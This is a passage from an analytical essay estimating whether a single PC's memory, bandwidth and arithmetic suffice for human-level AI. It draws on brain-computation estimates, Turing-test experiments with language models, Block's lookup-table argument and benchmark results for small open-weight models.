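These totals leave out the memory needed to store the wiring. A program that lists every connection needs another 37 bits per synapse to record which of 86 billion neurons the synapse connects to, about eight times as much as it needs for the synapse's strength. A program could save most of this memory if it could recompute the wiring from rules, or if it used a regular layout, as artificial networks do.

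Bandwidth also falls short, but by less. If spikes arrive at synapses 10^14 times a second and the program reads one 4.7-bit weight each time, it has to read 59 TB/s. The RTX 5090 moves 1.8 TB/s, which is too slow by a factor of about 33. Blackwell Ultra would be too slow by a factor of seven, and Rubin by a factor of nearly three. At 10^13 arrivals a second, the low end of Carlsmith's range, the requirement falls to 5.9 TB/s, which Blackwell Ultra and Rubin could meet but the RTX 5090 could not.

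Holding 59 TB would take about 1,840 RTX 5090s, which would cost roughly $12 million. Together they would have more than fifty times the necessary bandwidth and a 16-bit peak of 3.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, well above the top of Carlsmith's range. For a program with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, memory is therefore a much tighter limit than arithmetic. The cards would also have to exchange signals, which is much slower than reading their own memory.

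### Communication between neurons

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compares brains and computers by how fast they move information internally. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a supercomputer benchmark. The machine stores a very large network of points and links, and its score is the number of links it can follow each second. If neurons are the points and synapses are the links, each spike arriving at a synapse counts as following one link. AI Impacts estimated that the brain performs 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, up to about ten times as much as the supercomputers of the time. Renting that much capacity would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts' best guess was that the price would fall below $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

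The RTX 5090's memory bandwidth sets a rough upper limit on how many links it can follow per second. For each link, the card has to read about 5 bytes to find which neuron the link leads to. At 1.8 TB/s, it could follow at most 3.6 × 10^11 links per second, which is 50 to 1,800 times too few. The actual rate would be lower because the network would not fit in the card's memory.

This result uses the same count of spikes at synapses as Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate, so it isn't fully separate evidence against the PC. It also counts the work of finding each synapse's target. It may overstate that work for a brain, because many connections are short, and a program that stored neighbouring neurons together could follow many of them with a single read.

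### Whether a program needs as much memory as the brain

The most serious objection to running a human-level system on one PC is the shortage of memory, which falls short by a factor of 1,800 even at the low count of synapses. However, this figure is based on the assumption that the program needs about one parameter per synapse. An RTX 5090 can hold 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which is fewer than one for each neuron in the brain.

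A person's knowledge may take up far less space than their synapses could hold. Sandberg cites a 1986 estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist behind Landauer's limit) that people may learn only about a gigabit in a lifetime. The card could store that amount (125 megabytes) 256 times over. If Landauer was even roughly right, most of the brain's 59 TB cannot be separate remembered facts.

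The reply is a strong argument against treating 59 TB as a requirement, but a much weaker argument that 32 GB is enough. Landauer estimated how much people remember, and skills such as recognising a face or following an argument may take far more space than facts do. A learning system may also need spare capacity. Artificial networks often learn better with more parameters than they need to store what they learn, and the same could be true of brains. The only way to find out how far a program can shrink without losing ability is to build one.

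Another reply is that much of the brain's work is redundant or, like controlling the body, irrelevant to the task. ZME Science describes a review by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, who used a century of experiments on reaction times, typing and similar tasks. They estimate that human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in vastly more. At that rate, eighty years of thought and action without sleep would total about 3 GB.

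The brain's output of 10 bits per second is weak evidence about how much memory and arithmetic a program needs to work out that output, because a short answer can take a lot of work. A chess player who chooses among 32 legal moves produces only five bits, whether the choice was a guess or the result of an hour's analysis.

There is better evidence that the brain wastes resources on some tasks. Sandberg points out that sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. Carlsmith's example is multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which takes a person a great many spikes and a computer one FLOP. But evolution didn't shape brains for either task. Carlsmith thinks recognising objects is a fairer test, since animals have always had to spot food and predators, but his estimate from it is largely guesswork.

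These replies make it quite plausible that a program could need a hundred or a thousand times less memory than the synapse count implies, but they don't establish the 1,800-fold reduction needed to fit it on an RTX 5090. The workstation card would require a 600-fold reduction. The memory limit therefore casts doubt on premise 2 but doesn't refute it.

### What brain simulations need

Researchers who simulate brains can't make such savings so freely, because they want to reproduce the activity of the cells. Carlsmith reports that an early human-scale simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, whose simplified neuron model he used, would have needed 10,000 TB to store all the synaptic weights. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time-step. This replaced memory with extra computing, which is possible only when the wiring follows a rule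 and the synapses don't have to store anything the simulated brain has learned.

In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Electro-Communications simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model had nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and it ran more slowly than a living brain. Fugaku's speed of 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s is four times the top of Carlsmith's range of estimates for a human brain. A human brain has at least 3,800 times as many synapses as the model.

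The researchers modelled the branches of each neuron and the flow of charge through its membrane. Fugaku has about 15 million FLOP/s for each synapse in the model, whereas Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate allows at most 100. The simulation therefore shows how much computation this level of biological detail takes. It would be strong evidence against Carlsmith's range only if matching the brain's performance required the same level of detail, which the simulation doesn't establish.

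A brain simulation also needs data that a program built only to do the brain's tasks may not. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, divides the field's work into recording brain activity, mapping the connections between neurons, and building a working model of the brain and body. A faster computer helps directly only with the last. Without the recordings and maps, researchers have to guess many of the model's settings, so a large simulation can run without errors and still not behave like the animal.

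A program that only has to produce the right answers doesn't need to simulate brain cells. EfficientNet-B2, the image classifier that Carlsmith used to estimate the visual cortex's computing, takes about 10^9 FLOP per picture. At 10^14 FLOP/s, an RTX 5090 could in principle classify 100,000 pictures a second with it, although the card doesn't have enough memory to store the synapses of a human visual cortex. Classifying pictures is only a small part of what the visual cortex does, though.

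## The Turing test as the measure of human level

Whether a machine is powerful enough also depends on what a system must do to count as human-level. The best-known test is the one the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question of whether machines can think. The paper also contains an early form of the argument about PCs. Turing estimated how much storage a machine would need to do well in the test and concluded that hardware would not be the main difficulty.

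### Turing's game and his hardware estimate

Turing started from a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong just as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, the interrogator instead has to tell a machine from a person.

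The interrogator can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a chess problem, a sum and a request for a sonnet. The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100, as a person's might be, since the interrogator would recognize a machine that added instantly and perfectly.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate forecast, not the criterion for passing the test.

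The computers in Turing's forecast had a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes. He reported estimates of the brain's storage ranging from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits and leaned toward the lower values. He believed that the higher types of thinking used only a very small fraction of this and that visual impressions probably took up most of the rest. He would have been surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9. The computer then working at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits, roughly one six-thousandth of the capacity he forecast.

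Turing thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already, because some of their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. This was the weakest part of his estimate, because it left out how many neurons work in parallel.

Turing expected engineering to advance enough and wrote that "the problem is mainly one of programming". At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he calculated that sixty people could write the program in fifty years if they never threw anything away. He preferred the quicker method of writing a simple program like a child's mind and then educating it.

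An ordinary PC had roughly 10^9 bits of memory by 2000, but no program came close to passing the Turing test. This fits Turing's view that programming was the harder part, but it fits equally well with the possibility that 10^9 bits were too few.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, used Turing's figures to estimate the hardware needed for human-level AI. They reasoned that an interrogator can pose any intellectual problem as a question, so a machine that passes the test in its general form can solve any such problem. But Turing's figure of 10^9 binary digits was for a game against an average interrogator, and his forecast allowed only five minutes of questioning. They also took 10^7 binary digits to be his estimate of a practical capacity for passing the test, but he meant that engineers could already build a store of that size.

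### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The first strong evidence that a machine can pass the Turing test comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then had to choose which one was the person. The final data covered 1,023 of these games.

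Three of the four systems were large language models, which are programs trained to continue text. They were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. ELIZA served as a check that interrogators were not guessing at random, because it would have won about half its games if they were.

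Some models received only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave background information such as recent news. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI system as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
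|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if interrogators did no better than chance at telling it from a person. Both models passed with the persona prompt, and interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human significantly more often than they did the real people it was compared with. With the minimal prompt, neither model passed among the undergraduates.

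The result depends heavily on the pass mark. Turing's forecast required a machine to fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time, which both models did overall, even with the minimal prompt. ELIZA came within three percentage points of that mark among the Prolific participants. Its original program could be written in about 200 lines of BASIC, so 1960s hardware would have been enough to pass if the mark were slightly lower.

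The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without any change to the model. Failing the test is therefore poor evidence that a machine is too weak, since it may only need better instructions.

The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that it was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that "the real issue isn't raw brainpower" and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

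### Longer and harder versions

Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed time of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, Llama 3.1 405B in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time helped interrogators identify ELIZA, but they still picked the language models as the human more often than not.

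Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it would have seen much less Finnish than English in training. They had the model write its own persona prompt from the instructions given to the human players. Of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

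The test was less demanding than its length suggests, because judges asked an average of about five questions each while also answering another player's questions. With only 36 verdicts, it could also have missed a modest ability to tell the model from a person. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and this led them to the wrong verdict more often than the right one. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models.

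Other versions of the test are still hard for machines. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken conversation, human judges classified 73% of dialogues correctly.

Jones and Bergen did not specifically recruit experts in AI or psychology, pay interrogators for correct answers or let them practise with feedback. They suggest testing all of these, along with conversations of an hour or more. Participants who knew more about language models were no better at spotting them, but that is weak evidence about how well a trained examiner would do.

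### What a pass shows about the hardware

A pass shows only that the machine running the model was powerful enough for that test, not that it could handle anything harder or that a smaller machine would have failed. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5, so its result is little help in judging what a PC could do. Llama 3.1 405B is more useful because its weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. It also appears to be the smallest model known to have passed a standard three-party test.

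At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB. At 4 bits it would take up about 203 GB. That is more than six times the memory of an RTX 5090, but it would fit on three of the 96 GB workstation cards, which a small firm could put in one computer. Commodity hardware could therefore plausibly run a model that passes a short Turing test, provided that the compression doesn't make the model noticeably worse at it.

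The arithmetic is much less of a problem. At two FLOP per parameter, writing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP. The median conversation in the five-minute games had eight messages over 4.2 minutes, and messages were limited to 300 characters. If the model wrote four of the messages, each at the full 300 characters, it would produce a little over one token a second, which takes about 10^12 FLOP/s. Reading takes additional computation, but the machine can process the long opening prompt before the game starts.

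This is a tenth of the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain. It suggests that a short chat takes much less computing than everything a brain does, so a PC's success in such a chat would not show that it matches F.

Llama 3.1 405B used between 1,600 and 6,500 times the storage that Turing thought sufficient, depending on the number of bits per parameter. His estimate could still be right, because nobody knows how small a program could be and still pass the test.

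### A giant table of answers

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent at all. Because a program can fool judges, as ELIZA had shown, he considered a stricter standard, on which a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything an interrogator might say.

He then imagined a machine that meets even this standard for a conversation of fixed length. Its programmers write and store every sensible conversation that lasts, say, an hour. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly the same way and sends the next line. It would answer as well as a person, but only by looking things up. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers as well as on what they are.

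In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied that no such table could exist for a test of reasonable length. He assumed that English carries about one bit of information per letter and that a word has five letters. At 200 words a minute, speech then carries 16.7 bits a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so there are about 2^(16.7t) possible conversations lasting t seconds, and the table needs at least one bit of storage for each.

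For storage, Shieber assumed a device as large as the universe that holds one bit per cubic Planck length (a Planck length is about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres). It could store about 10^184 bits, enough for a conversation of 36.6 seconds. If the device also has to fetch its answers in time, at no more than the speed of light, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and one terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is only 5.6 seconds.

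Errors in these assumptions hardly matter, because doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds to the longest possible test. Shieber's conversion from metres to Planck lengths is wrong, which makes his storage estimate about 18 times too large, but correcting it shortens the test by a quarter of a second.

### Testing the reply for five minutes

At Shieber's rate, five minutes of conversation carries 5,000 bits, which allows about 10^1,505 different conversations. The universe in his calculation has 10^184 bits. Even if only the interrogator's half of the conversation counts, because the table needs just one prepared reply to each thing the interrogator might say, it would need more than 10^750 entries.

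The reply is weaker for short typed chats like those in Jones and Bergen's experiment. Suppose the interrogator sends four messages of ten words each. At five bits a word, the messages carry 200 bits, so there are about 10^60 possible versions. A table covering them all would fit easily within Shieber's limit for the universe, but it is still far beyond anything people could build. A storage device the size of the Earth, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would hold only about 10^39 bits.

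These counts also assume that the interrogator writes ordinary English. There are about 10^424 possible messages of 300 random letters, more than the number of bits in Shieber's universe. Such messages are a realistic challenge, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random keystrokes, or tried to override the model's instructions. A program could send one stock answer to all nonsense, but it would need a rule for recognising nonsense. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that Block's table has to be exhaustive and may not rely on such tricks.

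Shieber's reply doesn't refute Block's claim about what intelligence is, because even a physically impossible counterexample can refute a definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends the definition differently, by arguing that the fault in Block's machine lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. Shieber's summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), relies only on "the brute laws of physics", which is enough for a question about real hardware.

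A table as large as Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per parameter could cover only about two and a half seconds of conversation at Shieber's rate. The model held 15-minute conversations, so it must compute its answers from something far more compact than a list of conversations.

A compact program may still be unintelligent. Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe A.L.I.C.E., a chatbot that chose from a long list of canned answers and won the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, in 2000, 2001 and 2004. Another chatbot, Eugene Goostman, convinced 33% of its judges by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English. Such programs avoid difficult questions or give the judge a reason to excuse bad answers. The remedy is longer tests and better judges, since Shieber's argument about storage does not rule out these tactics.

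### How the definition changes the hardware

A short chat requires quick replies but little else from the machine. Much professional work has looser deadlines. In Carlsmith's example of reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week, a machine producing one token a second would have time for about 600,000 tokens. A slow machine could therefore write the review if its memory can hold a good enough model. Harder work may need a larger model, many more tokens, or both.

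The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, sets a much higher standard for artificial general intelligence. A system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which no human could do. If one model has to contain all the necessary skills, it may need more memory than a model that matches one person. But if a separate model for each occupation is enough, the machine can keep most of them on disk and load one at a time, so its fast memory only has to hold the largest one.

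Byrnes's standard, doing science as well as von Neumann, requires exceptional ability in a few fields rather than strong ability in all of them. Nobody knows which kind of ability would take more hardware.

Some definitions also require a system to remember and learn over a long period. *The Turing Test*, a draft essay, describes a hypothetical program that passes by exchanging emails with 100 people, none of whom suspects that it is a program. It has 400 two-way exchanges with each person, and the relationships develop as they would between human pen pals. The program would have to stay consistent with everything it had told each of them. The models in Jones and Bergen's experiment had to keep track of only the prompt and the current conversation.

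Learning a new job over several months is harder still. The experience is easy to store, since a person who took in 200 words a minute for eight hours a day over 120 working days would take in 11.5 million words, or about 70 megabytes of text. The difficult part is using it to get better at the job. One way is to keep written notes and consult them, which mainly takes extra reading. Another is to keep training the model, which takes much more memory than running it. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, so an RTX 5090 could fully train at most about 2 billion parameters, whereas it can hold 64 billion at 4 bits each. Methods that adjust only a small number of parameters need less memory, but it is unclear whether they would let a model learn a job as well as a person does.

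## What AI models running on one machine can do

People already run open-weight models, whose parameters are public, on PCs. They can therefore test whether any existing program is human-level on an ordinary computer, and measure how much arithmetic a capable program uses.

### The cost of writing a token

A language model writes text one token at a time. Each token takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, for every parameter the model uses. This estimate leaves out the work of relating each new token to the earlier text, which is small for short texts but grows with their length.

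A model with 30 billion parameters, each stored in 4 bits (half a byte), fills 15 GB, about half the memory of an RTX 5090. Each token takes 6 × 10^10 FLOP, so at 50 tokens a second, much faster than people read, the model uses 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is 0.3% of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, and less than a third of the bottom of his range.

Memory bandwidth limits the speed. Each token depends on the one before, so the card has to read all 15 GB again for every token. At 1.8 TB/s, it can do this 120 times a second. Its arithmetic units, running at a realistic 10^14 FLOP/s, could produce about 1,700 tokens a second if the data reached them in time, so they are idle more than 90% of the time.

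Unlike generated text, a prompt is available in full from the start. The card can fetch each parameter once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so a 10,000-token document takes about six seconds of arithmetic.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The model in this example is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small network chooses a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. This cuts the arithmetic and the reading by more than 90%, but the model still takes up as much memory because the next token may use different experts.

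Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compares this mixture-of-experts model with a dense model of 27 billion parameters in *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*. It found that on online services the mixture-of-experts model wrote 170 tokens a second and the dense model wrote 48. The mixture-of-experts model was only 3.5 times as fast with one-ninth as many active parameters, so fetching parameters is not the only thing that takes time.

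The table applies the 2-FLOP rule to models of very different sizes. The last model is Alibaba's flagship, whose size comes from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 4 bits | FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 18 GB | 3 × 10^11 |
| Dense model in the example | 30 billion | 30 billion | 15 GB | 3 × 10^12 |
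| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 203 GB | 4 × 10^13 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1,200 GB | 1 × 10^13 |

Even Qwen3.8-Max uses only about a tenth of the arithmetic an RTX 5090 can realistically deliver, but it needs nearly 40 times the card's memory.

### Long reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which increases the tokens per answer but hardly changes the FLOP per token. Alibaba's dense Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, took an average of 27.9 minutes per task at its highest effort setting in Artificial Analysis's main set of tests. At about 50 tokens a second, that is roughly 84,000 tokens, which take about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP to generate. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do as much arithmetic in under five seconds. Reading files and the results of earlier steps adds to the model's total.

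Long reasoning also takes up memory. To avoid repeating work, a model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache. In its study of consumer hardware, Epoch AI assumed a cache of about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens and 16 GB for 20,000. An RTX 5090 has room for about 40 billion parameters with the smaller cache, but only about 25 billion with the larger one. The card must also read the cache for each new token, so even 8,000 tokens of earlier text would lower the example's top speed from 120 tokens a second to about 80. Some newer designs need much less cache.

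### The strongest models that fit

By late 2026, the best models for a single consumer graphics card had around 30 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranks them on its Progress Index, a statistical estimate of general ability across many tests. On 20 November, Nanbeige4.3-33B led with 306 points and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B had 303. Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer had 267, and Google's Gemma 4 31B had 254. Alibaba has since released a successor, Qwen4 35B A3B.

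Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index allows a comparison with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The company says the index combines nine tests covering office work, programming, science and factual knowledge. The scores below come from two Artificial Analysis sources, *Qwen3.8 27B* and *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-6 Astra's size.

| Model and setting | Score | Tokens written for the whole index |
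|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 10 | 37.5 million |
| Qwen3.8 27B, highest effort | 20 | 128 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, lowest effort | 43 | 10.3 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 57 | 54.3 million |

Reasoning doubled the small model's score, but GPT-6 Astra at its lowest effort still scored more than twice as high, using a twelfth as many tokens. OpenAI has since replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked second on the index in November, so the gap between the small model and the best closed models is probably wider than the table shows.

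A PC owner may also get a slightly worse model than the one in the table, because rounding parameters to 4 bits loses some information. Still, the programmer Simon Willison has run the model on his laptop.

The small model looked far stronger on an earlier edition of the index. In August it scored 52, as Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. This tied it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and put it one point behind two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Qwen3.8-Max scored 58, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

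The current index uses harder tests. Qwen3.8 27B completes 80% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, but only 5.6% of those in Terminal-Bench 4.1. Easy tests can hide a large difference in ability between two models because both get most of the tasks right.

### What more memory buys

A desktop PC with a 96 GB workstation card can hold a model of about 150 billion parameters at 4 bits, with room for a cache. But in August 2026, Qwen3.8 27B outscored every open-weight model in Artificial Analysis's 40-to-150-billion-parameter class, as a commenter pointed out in the discussion *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*. The best choice for this PC was therefore the same 27-billion-parameter model that smaller machines can run, perhaps at higher precision or with a longer cache. This may have changed since, and the ranking could differ on the harder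 tests.

One reason is that many larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In April, Qwen3.5 27B scored the same as another Qwen3.5 model that has 122 billion parameters but uses 10 billion per token. A dense model with 150 billion parameters might do better, but the workstation card has the same memory bandwidth as an RTX 5090, so it could generate at most about 24 tokens a second with such a model.

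The two larger open-weight models that Willison mentioned would take up roughly 380 GB and 850 GB at 4 bits, so neither fits on one such card. Their results are good evidence about what people can run without a developer's permission, but not about what they can run on a PC. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index of general capability, but that comparison includes models of any size, so it is weak evidence about what home computers can do.

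### How long frontier performance takes to reach a PC

In its latest estimate for consumer hardware, from 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that would fit on the best graphics card of the time at 4 bits per parameter, allowing for the cache and other overheads. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then took the highest-scoring open-weight models below that limit, fitted one trend line to their scores and another to the scores of the best models overall, and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

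| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions across academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, ratings from users' votes between answers | 12.4 months |

The first three measures overlap because the index then included the other two tests. Epoch also left out models that keep some of their parameters outside the card's memory. Including them would shorten the lag somewhat, but they run more slowly.

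Epoch's main objection is that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The LM Arena result fits this, since users bring their own questions and the lag there is the longest. But users also vote for style and broad knowledge, so tuning may not be the reason. However, small models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena, compared with 80 for the best models.

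Epoch's data end in August 2025, but later results on similar tests fit its estimate. By April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at medium effort. Qwen3.8 27B now gets 90.5% on GPQA Diamond, while the best model in Epoch's data, Grok 4, got 87%. Qwen3.8 27B is far behind on the harder tests of late 2026, and neither result shows how long small models will take to catch up on those.

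The lag also depends only on when a card can run the model, not on when most people can afford the card. Epoch assumed that an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500, but by November 2026 the price was about $6,500.

### What small models still do poorly

Size matters most clearly for factual knowledge. The AA-Omniscience test subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 on it and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, although their overall results were level with GPT-5 at medium and low effort. GPT-5 scored −10 at both settings. Artificial Analysis attributes the difference to the number of parameters and thinks extra reasoning cannot make up for having fewer. A version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters scored −30, which supports this explanation because models from one family have much more in common than models from different companies.

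Small models also make false statements, but better training seems to help. Qwen3.8 27B answers only 17% of the questions in a newer edition of AA-Omniscience correctly. It avoids giving a wrong answer on 71% of the rest, so it is wrong on about 24% of all questions. Its score by the older formula would be about −6. The editions differ, so the comparison with −42 is imprecise, but a model of the same size now seems to guess much less often.

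The model still does very badly on long tasks. It scores 5.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 0.5% on a related test of scientific research, and 15% on a test of work on open-source software. It does better on shorter office procedures, at 48%, but that is still too low for it to be much use as an employee. Small error rates can add up to such results. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

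Better training methods have raised scores a great deal without extra parameters. On the August edition of the index, Qwen3.6 27B scored 38 and Qwen3.8 27B scored 52. Qwen3.8-Max, which is nearly 90 times larger, scored only 6 points more than Qwen3.8 27B. This suggests that earlier small models were weak largely because of how developers trained them. It does not show that better training alone can close the gap on the harder tests. Comparisons with GPT-6 Astra cannot separate the effects of size and training because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size or training methods.

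Large models are also weak at learning on the job. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a test that uses a complex board game to measure whether AI systems improve with experience, and reported that they struggle to. Systems in data centres have the same problem, so a PC's small memory cannot explain it.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that most of what a large model stores is unnecessary for thinking. He expects developers to compete to build a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that trades as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible for ability and looks up facts when needed. At 4 bits per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter core would take up 2 GB, which almost any recent PC could hold.

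In a 2024 passage that Willison quoted, Karpathy also argued that today's capable models are so large because they memorise a great deal in order to learn how to think. Developers train them to predict text from the internet, which mixes examples of thinking with facts. He concluded that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller", because developers need large models to rewrite the training data in a better form for small ones.

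The software engineer Sean Goedecke describes another way large models help small ones, called distillation. Ordinary training text shows a small model only which token came next. In distillation, the small model learns from the probabilities that a large model gives to every possible next token, so each example carries much more information. For instance, if the text has "five" where "5" would do just as well, the probabilities show that both are reasonable.

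The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, doubts that intelligence can be separated so neatly from knowledge. He thinks a version of himself with the same abstract intelligence but much less knowledge would in practice be "kind of dumb". Looking things up would only partly make up for the missing knowledge. A doctor has to know that a disease exists before thinking to check for its symptoms, and having to search for every such idea would make reasoning very slow.

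Recent small models give the idea some support. K2 Horizon 7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, scored 263 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in November 2026. That was more than Gemma 4 31B, which has over four times as many parameters and came out earlier the same year. But Qwen3.8 27B scored 40 points more, and no model of a few billion parameters has come close to the best closed models. Karpathy did not claim that one had, and in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast he put human-level AI about a decade away and said the largest models of the time had serious deficits.

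### From little arithmetic to human level

These models strengthen the case that a human-level program for a PC is possible. Qwen3.8 27B correctly answers most of the advanced science questions in GPQA Diamond and writes working code, using about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s to generate 50 tokens a second. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, the model uses about a three-hundredth as much. Before such models existed, someone could reasonably have believed that this kind of work needed nearly as much arithmetic as the whole brain does.

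The comparison has the same weakness as Carlsmith's estimate from image classifiers, since nobody knows what share of the brain a person uses to answer a science question. The model also fails at long tasks that people manage, so it may use less arithmetic partly because it does less. Its success shows that some valuable intellectual work takes little arithmetic, but the work it cannot do might take much more.

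The evidence is against the claim that an existing program is already human-level on a PC. The strongest models that run on one graphics card score about a third as high as GPT-6 Astra on the current index and complete very few of its longer tasks. The index doesn't compare models with people, but a worker who could finish only one in twenty of its command-line tasks would fall well short of Carlsmith's example of a programmer who produces working code within an hour.

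Companies would run even small models in data centres, because it is cheaper to serve many users with each read of the parameters. So the fact that the best systems run there is weaker evidence than it seems that they need more than a PC. There are two better pieces of evidence. Qwen3.8-Max, whose size is public, outscores its small sibling and cannot fit on a PC, and knowledge scores rise with size within one model family.

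If the lag Epoch reports also held for a human-level model, a model running on a gaming card could match it about a year after it first ran in a data centre. The lag would have to hold on long tasks and broad knowledge, where small models are weakest. Developers would still need far more hardware than a PC has to build the first human-level model.

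## Training compute and data

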